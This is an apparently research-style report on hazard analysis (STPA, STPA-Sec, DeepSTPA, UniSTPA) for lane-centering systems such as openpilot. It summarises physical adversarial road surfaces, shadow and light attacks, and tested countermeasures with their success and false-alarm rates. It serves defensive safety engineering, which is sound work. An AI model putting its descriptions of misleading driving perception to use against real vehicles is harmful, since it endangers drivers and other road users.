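### Correct for the path, unsafe for the lane

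In the generic design that Becker and colleagues analyzed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the controller steers to return the car to the reference trajectory. Anyone who fills in a table of unsafe commands for this design has to decide whether to measure the car's position relative to that trajectory, as the controller does, or relative to the true lane.

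The choice decides whether the table contains the openpilot result at all. In Sato and colleagues' tests, the altered surface bent the estimated lane lines to the left, and the reference trajectory bent with them. On a straight road, the leftward steering command would look like this:

| Moment | True position of the car | Judged against the reference trajectory | Judged against the true lane |
|---|---|---|---|
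| The altered surface takes effect | Middle of the lane | Correct, because the path bends left | Unnecessary, but not yet hazardous |
| The car nears the left line | Close to the left edge | Correct, because the path still bends left | UCA: a leftward command given close to the left edge |
| The car crosses the line | Partly outside the lane | Correct, if the false path continues | UCA: a leftward command applied too long |

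If an unsafe command is defined as one that steers the car away from the reference trajectory, the attack produces none, because the controller follows the false trajectory well. A table built on that definition would omit the commands that steered the car out of its lane. It would also list as unsafe a command to the right that would have kept the car in its lane, because that command would have taken the car away from the false trajectory.

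The handbook says a context must describe the true state of the world, so it should use the actual lane rather than the controller's estimate. An analyst could still use the estimate by mistake, because Thomas's context tables use the variables in the controller's process model, where the lane is the estimated one. The analyst has to keep that variable but set its value according to the actual road. In ordinary driving, the estimated and actual lanes agree closely enough that nobody would notice which one the table used.

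Measuring distance from the true lane puts the unsafe command in the table but leaves little time to act on it. The 2022 Virginia study treated steering toward a lane edge as unsafe when the car was within 10 centimeters of it. If the drift grows with the cube of time, as in the calculation above, a car leaving a highway lane is that close to the edge for only about the last twentieth of a second. An analyst can use the row to specify what the car must never do, but a monitor that waited for the same condition would respond far too late.

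The next step is to ask why the controller would give the command. Becker and colleagues assign lane detection to the sensors, so in their design the cause is that the sensors reported the wrong lane boundaries. This explanation is correct and applies to the openpilot result, but it applies equally to worn paint and does not identify which road surfaces would cause the sensors to report the wrong boundaries.

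### Newer models and production cars

openpilot has changed a great deal since version 0.6.6. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts openpilot to follow a navigation route, starts from a production model called Cinque. The part of Cinque that processes images has about 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and the model outputs a driving plan. Before further training, steering errors were the main reason why the project's test scenes scored zero. Those scenes contained no deliberate attack, so they don't show whether an altered road would mislead Cinque as it misled the 2021 version.

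*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) provides some evidence from a version in between, openpilot 0.9.5, which it tested with patterns of light on the road. In simulation, the system treated the light as lane lines, and in two of three scenarios the car committed a safety violation in up to 100% of runs. In the third, it did so mainly at higher speeds.

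The researchers then tried this outdoors with a Honda Civic running openpilot, and the car left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. Unlike the Camry trials, this test put a real pattern in front of a real camera in a moving car. But it took place on a private site, in a marked lane only 1.6 meters wide. A Civic is about 1.8 meters wide, so it could not have stayed inside those lines even with perfect lane detection. The paper reports the collision but no success rate, so it does not show how often this would happen on a normal road.

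Ordinary features of the road can have similar effects. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested shadows, reflections, tire marks and other features that look like lane lines or hide them. Conventional lane detection models lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy on average. When the researchers ran openpilot in simulation, tire marks led the car into a wall. They also tested LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model that processes images. It drifted beyond Sato and colleagues' limit for local roads in 77.5% of tests with such features and 11.25% of tests without them.

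Zhang and colleagues also ran small robot cars on a model road. One type, with a conventional lane detector, completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions but only 9 of 40 with shadows or road damage. It moved at 0.2 meters per second and chose between left, right and straight every half second, so these results are weak evidence about full-size cars. The comparison of model types is more useful for hazard analysis. Shadows did the most harm to conventional lane detectors and the least to models that combine images and language. Objects obstructing the road caused the combined models the most trouble. An analyst who ranked the causes for one type of model and applied that ranking to the other would get the order wrong.

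Some driving systems can use other information to override a misled network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three research driving programs in simulation, without changing their code. Two of them also receive GPS points along the route. If the network's predicted path deviates too far from the next point, the program steers toward that point instead. The attacks could make the networks predict the wrong steering, but these rules and the conventional controllers sometimes kept the car from following those predictions. Attacks that stopped the car transferred between programs more easily than attacks on steering.

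Unlike openpilot's Panda checks, the GPS rule uses information about where the route goes, but Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in normal driving. All three programs came from a research competition, and as far as the researchers know, no deployed car uses them.

Newer planners can also cause collisions without leaving the lane, and an analysis whose only hazard was leaving the lane would miss them. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested image patches against four planners that use generative models to propose a path. A patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged. The planned paths had no broader failures. The study used a benchmark of driving logs. Across all the logs, one planner was much less sensitive to the patches than its weakness to direct image changes would suggest.

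Attack tests on carmakers' own systems have also covered functions other than steering. UC Irvine (2025) reported that its researchers had carried out the first large-scale evaluation of attacks on traffic sign recognition in top-selling car brands. Cheap physical attacks could hide real signs from some cars and make others detect signs that did not exist. However, a sign detector's errors do not build up through the steering as a lane detector's do.

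There is better evidence on what production cars show the driver about lane detection. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied the dashboard display that indicates whether lane keeping assist has detected the lane, using about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. The reference was the confidence of openpilot's vision model, which observed the same road from a separate device. In half of the periods when that confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the car's display never changed to "not detected". The share was 54% for Hyundai, 50% for Toyota and Lexus, and 10% for the one Honda model.

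When the display reported a problem, it usually did so at once, so the failure was a missing report, not a late one. When the display still showed the lane as detected but openpilot's confidence was low, and the driver was not controlling the steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane.

The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so the rates would probably be lower on an average trip. The reference is only another network's confidence, so Yang and colleagues could identify moments when openpilot's model had low confidence in the lane lines, but not moments when it had high confidence in the wrong lines. An altered road could cause that second error, and a display that depended on confidence would not change in response.

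## Countermeasures tested on misled lane detection

STPA turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. Openpilot left its lane because it steered left when the car was close to the left edge, so the corresponding constraint is that lane centering must not steer left when the car is close to that edge. But the controller can't follow this constraint while its lane estimate puts the edge in the wrong place. The wrong estimate therefore requires a second constraint, that lane centering must not keep steering on a lane estimate when there is reason to distrust it.

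A car with no way of checking its lane estimate satisfies this constraint as written, because it never has a reason to distrust the estimate. The constraint is useful only if the car has a detector that can tell when the estimate is probably wrong. The detector has to respond quickly, since the car in the 2021 openpilot study left its lane after about 0.9 seconds. It must also rarely raise an alarm on ordinary roads. After an alarm, the car needs something safer to do than follow the estimate. An analyst can derive these requirements with STPA, but needs experiments to find out whether a design meets them.

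### Filtering images and retraining networks

The simplest countermeasures are meant to prevent the wrong lane estimate. Sato and colleagues tested five ways of processing the camera image before it reaches openpilot's network: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, added random noise, blurring, and an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and reconstructs the image.

Sato and colleagues varied the strength of each filter and measured how often the attack succeeded and how often openpilot stayed in its lane on unaltered roads. Strong filtering reduced the attack's success but also made openpilot leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that fully preserved normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. They suggest that such filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to notice, whereas the pattern on an altered road is visible. A filter strong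 enough to erase visible marks on asphalt would probably erase worn lane lines too.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in the openpilot network's estimates of the distance to the car ahead. At distances under 20 meters, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 meters. Blurring the image reduced this to 26 meters, and a filter that made random changes to the image reduced it to 5 meters. But when the image contained only weak random noise, the same filter increased the error for cars 60 to 80 meters away from 0.14 meters to about 24 meters. As the study defines them, the attacks were not adapted to the filters.

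Engineers can also change the network itself through adversarial training, which adds misleading images to the training data. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes this as two nested searches. The inner search finds the change to an image, within a set limit, that causes the largest error, and the outer search adjusts the network to minimize that error. The network therefore learns to resist the kinds of change that the inner search covers, but may not resist others.

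*Securing the Lane* (2025) reports that adversarial training and added noise both made attacks on several lane detection models much less successful in a simulator, without reducing accuracy. Blurring did not work well. The noise result conflicts with that of Sato and colleagues, perhaps because the networks differed, or because a model can keep its accuracy on images and still steer a car badly. The abstract does not mention an attacker who knew of the defenses. Zhang and colleagues trained lane detection models on difficult examples and improved their performance by 4.23% on images with shadows, reflections and similar features, but they excluded deliberate attacks.

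Randomized smoothing, which Yan and Yin also describe, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ and the next most common has a probability of at most p₂. No change to the image smaller than R can then alter the answer, where

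R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing just 42 of them by 0.1 exceeds that limit, and a stretch of road fills far more of the image. The theorem also applies to networks that choose between categories, while a lane detection model estimates positions.

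### Steering by uncertainty

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* proposes a design meant to limit what the car does when its network is misled. The paper reports that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines fell sharply as the car approached the altered surface but stayed fairly steady on unaltered roads. When confidence falls below a threshold, the design switches to a second network that also estimates how far off each point on a lane line might be.

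Part of this uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For each point, the network outputs a predicted position μ and a variance s², and training minimizes

½ log s² + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

where y is the true position. A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the first term discourages the network from giving a large variance everywhere.

The rest of the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. The system runs the network 20 times on the same image, randomly switching off about a fifth of its units each time, and measures how much the predicted positions vary. They should vary more for an image unlike those in the training data. The system adds this variance to the first one and takes the square root of the total as the margin of error for each point.

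The planner then moves both lane lines inward by this margin. Because the margin grows with distance, the lines converge and enclose a roughly triangular area ahead of the car. The planner averages the two lines, giving more weight to the one with less uncertainty. If the left line had twice the uncertainty of the right, it would get a third of the weight. Finally, the planner combines this average with openpilot's usual path, weighting the usual path by the network's confidence. At a confidence of 0.3, the usual path would count for 30%.

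The system also stores the network's last seven outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and plans from the one with the highest confidence. At the tested speed, the car travels 7 meters in that time, and each predicted path reaches about 100 meters ahead, so a slightly old estimate is still usable.

The steering controller tries to follow the new path but also applies a penalty that rises exponentially as the car nears either of the narrowed lines. While confidence remains low, the car brakes hard toward a set minimum speed.

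The researchers first tested the new design on recorded images of a straight four-lane highway at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), using a model of the car's motion to update the images. The original openpilot drifted more than 1.5 meters sideways, and the new design reduced the drift by about 67%. The recordings fixed the car's speed, so braking did not contribute to this result. In a driving simulator, with several versions of the altered surface, the original drifted 0.8 to 1.2 meters and the new design 0.1 to 0.4 meters, a reduction of 55% to 91%.

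A car that drifts 0.4 meters stays inside a highway lane, but the drift exceeds the 0.285 meters that Sato and colleagues allowed on a local road. The researchers used the existing attack on openpilot and reported no test against an attacker who knew about the mitigation.

This design comes closer to the constraint than the filters do, because it changes how the car steers when confidence is low. However, the narrowed lines still come from a network processing the same altered road, and the usual path keeps some weight. The study also gives no false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues found periods of low confidence in openpilot's vision model during ordinary driving, so false alarms seem likely.

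### A second network that checks the lines

Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built a detector that checks each line the lane detection model has found, without relying on that model's confidence. It cuts out the strip of image along the line, straightens it and classifies it as a real or false lane line. This is easier than finding lines in a whole scene, so a network with only three layers can do it, and the check adds about 10% to the processing time.

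The researchers also tested it against attackers who knew of the detector. Its performance depended on how many real lines they let it reject:

| Real lines wrongly rejected | False lines missed: whole image altered, attacker unaware of the detector | False lines missed: whole image altered, attacker aware | False lines missed: patch scaled like one on the road, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
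| 1% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

The results for road patches are good, and are some of the strongest evidence for any of these defenses because the attackers knew about the defense. But a 5% false rejection rate is high for a moving car. With two lane lines in each image and 20 images a second, the detector would wrongly reject two lines a second on average. Waiting for several rejections in a row would reduce the false alarms, but it would also use up some of the 0.9 seconds. The tests used still images with computer-generated changes, so they did not measure this delay or its effect on steering.

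### Maps, other sensors and independence

A car can also compare the detected lane with information from sources other than the camera. Sato and colleagues (2021) discussed lidar, which measures reflected laser light and can detect lane paint, and detailed maps that include lane lines. They judged maps more feasible because lidar then cost at least $4,000 per unit and was uncommon in cars with lane centering. But someone has to survey every road and keep the maps up to date.

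In 2024, Sato, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid that cost by using ordinary navigation maps. *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* describes their system, LaneGuard, which takes the shape of the road from the map and shifts it to pass through the car's position. It then measures the area between that curve and the center of the detected lane over the next 20 meters. In normal driving the area averaged about 29 square meters, an average gap of 1.4 meters. Under attack it averaged 141 square meters, a gap of 7 meters. The alarm threshold was about 90 square meters, a gap of 4.5 meters.

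LaneGuard detected 89% of the attacks in 80 simulated scenarios but raised false alarms in 12% of images from normal driving. Some false alarms occurred because the system had matched the car to the wrong point on the map, and others because the car was not pointing exactly along the road. Combining several images did not help, probably because the same error persisted from one image to the next.

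The researchers added a simulated error to the detected lane while a person drove on a real highway. LaneGuard raised no false alarms and missed the error in only four single images. However, the route was 2 kilometers long, so one pass at about 120 km/h took about a minute. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew of LaneGuard. They argue that such an attacker would need more time to move the car out of its lane, which would give the driver a better chance to react.

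A second source of information is independent only if whatever misleads the first is unlikely to mislead it too. openpilot's lane departure warning was not independent because it used the same lane estimate as the steering. Maps that a car builds from its own sensors as it drives may not be independent either, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines physical attacks on these. A stored map does not change when someone alters the road, but the car must know its own position to use the map.

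That position usually comes from satellites, and *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) warns that false signals can shift it gradually enough to look plausible. An attacker would then have to alter the road and falsify the satellite signal, which is harder than altering the road alone. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes the opposite check, using camera images to help detect false satellite positions. If a car used each source to check the other, a disagreement would show that something was wrong but not which source to trust.

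The second source also has to measure the quantity that the attack falsifies. In the 2025 openpilot simulations by Chen and colleagues, emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance to the car ahead when it had its own distance data, and 19% of them when it used the false distance. Separate distance data made almost no difference against false road curvature, because it contained no information about the lane.

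### After the alarm

Some studies of detectors do not cover what the vehicle should do after an alarm. *AD2* (2026) describes a network that detects attacks on driving systems that use a single network to turn camera images into driving decisions. These attacks disturb the camera with sound or electromagnetic signals rather than altering the road. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they left switching to a backup controller for future work.

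Chen and colleagues tested a backup, a network trained to calculate acceleration and steering from the previous 0.2 seconds of driving. It took over when its commands diverged far enough from openpilot's. Even though the simulation supplied it with correct data, it prevented only 40% of the accidents caused by curvature errors, fewer than a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time did. When the error was in the distance to the car ahead, the backup prevented nearly all collisions with that car, but the share of runs that ended outside the lane or in a side collision rose from 17.5% to 66%. Replacing a distrusted estimate with a correct one is therefore not enough if the backup steers badly.

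With the driver, command checks and emergency braking all active, the simulated car avoided 47% of the accidents from curvature errors on a dry road. It avoided only 18% when the researchers reduced the road's friction by three quarters to imitate ice.

An analyst can also apply STPA's four categories to the commands of a detector and a backup. Braking hard because of a false alarm is unsafe when another car is close behind. Returning the steering to the driver too late is unsafe when the car is already leaving its lane. Switching lane centering off in the middle of a bend is unsafe if the driver's hands are off the wheel. The analyst can find these unsafe commands without knowing how well the detector works.

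STPA does not estimate probabilities, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether 89% detection with 12% false alarms is good enough. That depends on how often altered roads occur, how much harm a false alarm does and how much detection worsens when the attacker knows of the defense. Xu and colleagues measured this last effect, but only on still images. The LaneGuard tests used a real car but did not include an attacker who knew of the defense.

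## STPA-Sec: adding a deliberate attacker to the analysis

Unlike worn paint, an attacker who knows about a defense can plan around it. The STPA handbook deals with attackers by adding one question to the search for causes. Leveson and William Young, also at MIT, had already proposed a security version of the method, called STPA-Sec. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents it as a top-down analysis for a team of security specialists, operators and experts in the system's field. The team looks for vulnerable states that a threat could exploit, and for constraints that would keep the system out of them, rather than treating threats as the immediate cause of a loss.

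### Losses before threats

In a conventional security analysis, analysts first ask who might want to harm the system, what those people can do and how they would probably attack, and then add defenses against that attack. An STPA-Sec team first agrees on the losses it must prevent. It follows standard STPA until it has listed the unsafe control actions, and only then asks how an adversary could cause each one.

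One argument for starting with losses is that a system has few unacceptable losses but many possible threats. Reviewers can trace every later entry back to a short initial list and are more likely to notice a gap. STPA-Sec's developers accept that nobody can prove that the resulting list of causes is complete, because no formal model describes everything the system might do.

They also argue that engineers can study and change their own design but have to guess at an attacker's motives and skills. Engineers who guess wrong may guard against a sophisticated attack and leave the system open to a simple one.

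Lane centering fits this argument because a team that starts with the UCA has one entry that covers both an altered road and a hacker with access to the car's electronics, like the attacker in the 2022 Virginia study. If the team had started by listing such hackers, it could easily have left out the altered road.

STPA-Sec's developers give the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In their account, the controller's process model showed the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were, so the controller commanded them to speed up when they were already at their limit. A misled lane-centering controller likewise issues an unsafe command because its process model is wrong.

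Leveson has since gone further in merging the two fields. In slides for a conference talk, Leveson (2019) includes intentional losses among the losses to prevent and defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way. Leveson (2020) proposes one definition that covers safety and security, and wants security to mean more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. That broader meaning matters for altered roads, because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

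An analysis that starts from losses still has to consider threats later. Xu and colleagues, for example, had to decide what an attacker might do before they could measure how many false lines their detector missed.

### What intent changes

Most of an STPA-Sec analysis of lane centering would look the same as the plain version:

| Step | Plain STPA | What STPA-Sec adds |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Injury or damage to the car | Possibly others, such as stolen information |
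| Hazards | The car leaves its lane while lane centering is on | Nothing, unless there is a new loss |
| Control structure | Driver, lane-centering controller and car | Nothing |
| UCAs | A leftward command given close to the left edge | Nothing, unless there is a new hazard |
| Loss scenarios | The network misplaces a lane line because the paint has worn away | The network misplaces a lane line because someone altered the road for that purpose |

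STPA-Sec's developers conclude that the source of a disruption does not really matter, only how well the system controls its effects. That holds for the constraint that the car must not steer out of its lane, which applies whatever misled the network.

Treating an attack like an accident is less suitable when engineers have to judge whether a safeguard works. Xu and colleagues' detector missed more false lines when the attackers knew about it, whereas paint does not wear in ways designed to evade a detector. Sato and colleagues also computed their pattern to keep the error in one direction, which rarely happens for long by chance.

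Two loss scenarios can therefore lead to the same UCA but require different tests. An analyst who wrote a single scenario, "the network misplaces the line", to cover both wear and sabotage would still derive the right constraint. But engineers might then test the safeguard only on worn roads and overestimate how well it works. To prevent that, the sabotage scenario would have to state what the attacker knows about the safeguard.

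### Guide words, data flows and device diagrams

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, tried STPA-Sec on the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. The system must keep voltage and current within limits that depend on the battery and the charging phase, because exceeding them can damage the battery. They found several limitations in the security part of the method and proposed improvements, which they say made high-level security scenarios easier to identify.

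Their improvements include guide words, which are short prompts for an analyst looking for causes. Examples include tampered feedback, an injected, manipulated control algorithm, and deliberate congestion of a feedback path. Prompts like these had long existed for accidental causes, but a safety engineer told only to "consider an adversary" has little to go on.

"Tampered feedback" is the closest match for an altered road, but an awkward one. The phrase suggests that someone changes a signal between the sensor and the controller, whereas in the openpilot experiments the camera sent an accurate picture of an altered road. An experienced analyst might include that under tampered feedback, but another might check the camera's cable and software, find them secure and never consider the road.

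*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also says that STPA-Sec lacks efficient guidance and pays too little attention to losses that involve information but not safety, such as a breach of confidentiality. Its proposed variant follows the data through the system, and the paper compares it with the original on a digital car key, for which secrecy matters. The criticism about information losses has little bearing on lane centering, where the danger comes from false information, not leaked information.

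*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) analyzes safety and security together, using an electricity grid as its example. A control structure shows that one controller sends commands to another, but not which devices and network links carry them. Hackers attack those devices and links. STPA-SafeSec adds a diagram of them, so an analyst can trace a weakness in a particular device to the hazard it could cause. A similar diagram of a car would probably include the camera and its connections but leave out the road.

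Later work has brought lists of threats back into the method. According to *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), Liu and colleagues combined STPA-SafeSec with STRIDE, a widely used checklist of six kinds of threat to software, for use on connected automated vehicles. Their version also uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to quantify the risks. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* adds a model of the adversary to a modified STPA for critical infrastructure and connects the analysis to Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems.

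### A boat analyzed twice

There is some evidence on how much STPA-Sec misses without such a list. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, used the Revolt, a three-meter scale model of an autonomous cargo ship. They had already analyzed it with STPA and then with STPA-Sec, using the guide words from the battery study. They went back over the same boat with five techniques for modeling threats and counted the threats that STPA-Sec alone had not revealed:

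| Technique added to STPA-Sec | What the analyst draws | New threats or vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Where data enters, moves and is stored | 5 |
| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each function | 2 |
| Attack tree | The ways of reaching an attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business process model | The steps in operating the boat | 1 |
| Socio-technical model | The goals of people and systems, and what they exchange | 0 |

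The five threats from the data flow diagram mostly concerned missing encryption. Torkildson and colleagues explain that an analyst who follows control loops can overlook data that seems irrelevant to controlling the boat.

They then reversed the usual order and analyzed security before safety. The new data flow diagram included elements missing from the earlier one, such as a 4G connection. The team identified four more groups of messages that needed encryption and concluded that tampering with any of them could lead to a UCA. They recommend modeling threats before and after the safety analysis.

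This directly challenges the case for leaving threats until last, but the evidence is limited. The same team analyzed the same boat again, so some of the extra findings may have come from the second look rather than the new order. The counts are also small, and the paper does not rank the threats by how dangerous they are.

One of the four groups is messages from sensors, such as video cameras, to the controllers. Encrypting those messages would protect the images from anyone on the boat's network. It would not protect against an altered road, because the camera would encrypt an accurate image of the alteration and the lane detector would misread that image after decryption. An analyst who adds a data flow diagram may therefore still overlook the scene in front of the camera, even when the diagram includes the camera.

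### Automating the search for attacks

A guide word can prompt an analyst to ask about tampering, but the answer still depends on what the analyst knows. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a tool meant to supply that knowledge automatically for medical devices that use machine learning. The tool looks for ways to feed false data to a trained model in use, which is broadly what an altered road does to a lane detection model. Alemzadeh, who co-wrote the Virginia studies of openpilot, also worked on *SAMD*.

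Hallajiyan and colleagues reviewed the existing software for STPA and found that it left much of this work to the user. A-STPA and its successor XSTAMPP help an analyst draw the control structure and link unsafe commands to hazards. SafetyHAT, made for the transportation sector, adds prompts suited to vehicles. With all three, the analyst still has to identify the causes, and none covers malicious data. WebSTAMP, which provides guiding questions, and SOT, which suggests causes from earlier analyses, do cover security, but both rely heavily on the user's knowledge of vulnerabilities.

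The researchers expect manufacturers to manage the early steps, because manufacturers know what their device does and how clinicians use it. They expect difficulty later, when the analyst has to work out how an attacker could make a command unsafe and what would prevent it. Oscarsson and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their workshops.

SAMD starts from a control structure that the analyst provides. It searches the device's documents for the technologies the device uses, such as operating systems and wireless protocols. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries from a public database of known software vulnerabilities. A language model selects those that could let someone falsify the data, then writes an attack scenario for each in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

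The researchers tested SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. One recommends insulin doses, one measures bone density, one examines retinal photographs, one assesses embryos, and one measures pulse and breathing from video. SAMD identified all 30 technologies named in the documents, though manufacturers keep many others confidential. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and flagged 57 as relevant. The researchers checked those 57 by hand and agreed that 36 (63%) were relevant.

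To see whether the tool had wrongly discarded any relevant vulnerabilities, they examined 22 of the other 108 and found none. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if five of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would have missed all five about 31% of the time. The check also could not find vulnerabilities that the tool never retrieved, including those too old to be among the ten most recent.

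The researchers had two other language models judge the 36 scenarios, and counted a scenario as correct only if both models accepted every step. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the mean of the five devices' scores. Four devices scored 100%, and the retinal device, which accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios, scored 76.5%. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. Human reviewers assessed only five scenarios, one per device, when choosing which language model to use.

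SAMD took a little over three minutes to analyze the retinal device, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend that a person review the results.

For an altered road, SAMD's main limitation is that it searches a database of known software vulnerabilities. Each scenario combines one of these with a known weakness of the machine learning model, which a separate tool supplies. SAMD therefore works out how someone could get false data to the model, not which false data would mislead it. The database has no entry for a road surface, so a direct adaptation for cars would probably not consider it. A newer language model might write better scenarios than GPT-4o, which SAMD used, but it would still use the same database.

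The retinal device's known weakness, for example, was that changes in a photograph's exposure can mislead the network. Exposure depends on light and the camera, but in the published scenario, the attacker exploits a vulnerability in the viewing software and changes the exposure of the stored image. SAMD's list of technologies does include one physical weakness, susceptibility to electromagnetic interference. None of the five devices' documents mentioned it, so that part of the tool went untested.

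### The missing road surface

Security methods may overlook roads partly for historical reasons. Fleming observes in *Introduction to STPA-Sec* that cybersecurity developed around pure software systems, not systems that act on the physical world. The vocabulary of Becker and colleagues' government study of lane centering reflects this history. It has entries for a "malicious intruder", a term that suggests somebody getting into the car's electronics.

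A worked example from the Object Management Group, a consortium that publishes modeling standards, comes closer to including the surroundings. It uses a car's automatic headlamps to show how to record an STPA-Sec analysis in a standard notation. The control structure includes the environment as a source of inputs to the headlamp system, such as ambient light, fog, rain and obstacles. One UCA is that the system turns the headlamps on too late after a sudden drop in light. In the loss scenario, processing delays make the command late. The contributing factors are bad weather, which makes the light change repeatedly, and an attacker who interferes with process control.

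In this example, the weather is the accidental cause and the attacker works through the control system. The example does not consider that someone might deliberately change what the sensors are exposed to. It was written to demonstrate a notation, so it need not list every cause, and headlamps do not depend on lane lines. But its division between natural causes and the attacker would leave out an altered road.

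Engineers have applied security versions of STPA to autonomous vehicles, for example in a study of automatic emergency braking. No published STPA-Sec analysis of a car has turned up that includes the road surface as a route of attack, although one may exist. The method allows it, and an analyst who has heard of the Tesla and openpilot experiments could quickly add "someone alters the road" to the causes of a wrong lane estimate. Before those experiments, the analyst would have had to think of it unaided, and STPA-Sec's guide words and databases would have pointed toward the car's network instead.

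## Extending STPA to learned components: DeepSTPA and UniSTPA

STPA-Sec adds an attacker to the analysis but leaves the lane detection model as a single box in the control structure. Two other extensions, DeepSTPA and UniSTPA, analyze the model's internal parts and how engineers built them. Their developers argue that plain STPA misses hazards specific to machine learning. Whether they are right depends on what STPA assumes about a component.

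### What STPA expects of a component

In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, engineers fill in a control structure by giving each controller its responsibilities, working out what information it needs to carry them out, and then choosing feedback that can supply that information. In the handbook's aircraft example, the brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs to detect when the aircraft is skidding, and wheel speeds can provide this information.

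An analyst can reason about lane centering in the same way. To hold the car in its lane, the controller has to know where the lane lines are, which it gets from camera images. An engineer can write down a rule for recognizing a skid from wheel speeds and check it against the physics of tires, but nobody has a comparable rule for recognizing a lane line from pixels. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, note that developers do not explicitly specify or implement a learned function, which makes it hard to analyze with established safety methods. "Find the lane lines" is a clear responsibility, but it doesn't specify whether a tar seam or half a worn dash should count as a lane line.

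Some engineers have tried to use STPA to write better specifications. The program of SAFECOMP (2022), a conference on computer safety, lists *Application of STPA for the Elicitation of Safety Requirements*, a study by Esra Acar Celik and colleagues of a learned perception component for cars. The co-authors include engineers from Bosch, BMW and Continental. The title mentions safety requirements but not attacks. The problem was still open three years later, when *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) called the systematic specification of such requirements one of the most significant challenges in the field. A requirement is traceable if an engineer can follow it back to the hazard it is meant to prevent.

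STPA also expects the analyst to write down a controller's process model. This is fairly easy for the older openpilot design, which output each lane line separately, but not for the newer one, where whatever the network represents about the lane is spread across its parameters. Even in the older design, an analyst could name the lane estimate but not the image features it was based on.

The third expectation is that a limited set of prompts will lead the analyst to the causes of wrong feedback. The handbook's prompts for sensors include failure, loss of power, delay, gradual degradation and unanticipated conditions in the surroundings. These can be enough for a wheel sensor, but Molloy and McDermid note that learned models often fail on data unlike their training data and are often overconfident about rare inputs. The prompt about unanticipated conditions covers these cases but does not help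 an analyst identify them in advance.

### The case for leaving the box closed

The reply to all three points is that STPA does not require a theory of how the network goes wrong. The analyst only has to accept that the lane estimate could be wrong and ask what the car would do then.

The handbook supports much of this reply. It warns that a feedback arrow in a control structure shows only that the design includes a way to send the information, not that the information will be accurate. It also allows for some mistakes in the diagram. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will not consider in the third step what happens when that command is missing or late, but will find the same scenario in the fourth step when considering missing or late feedback. By the same reasoning, it may not matter much whether the analyst puts the neural network in the sensor or in the controller.

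Two of the handbook's prompts also fit an accurate camera image of an altered road fairly well, and better than the "tampered feedback" of the security guide words does. One is a sensor that reports correct but misleading information, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked but the aircraft is still moving. The other is a controller that receives correct feedback and misinterprets it. In the handbook's example, anti-skid braking briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero, and the brake computer treats the aircraft as stopped.

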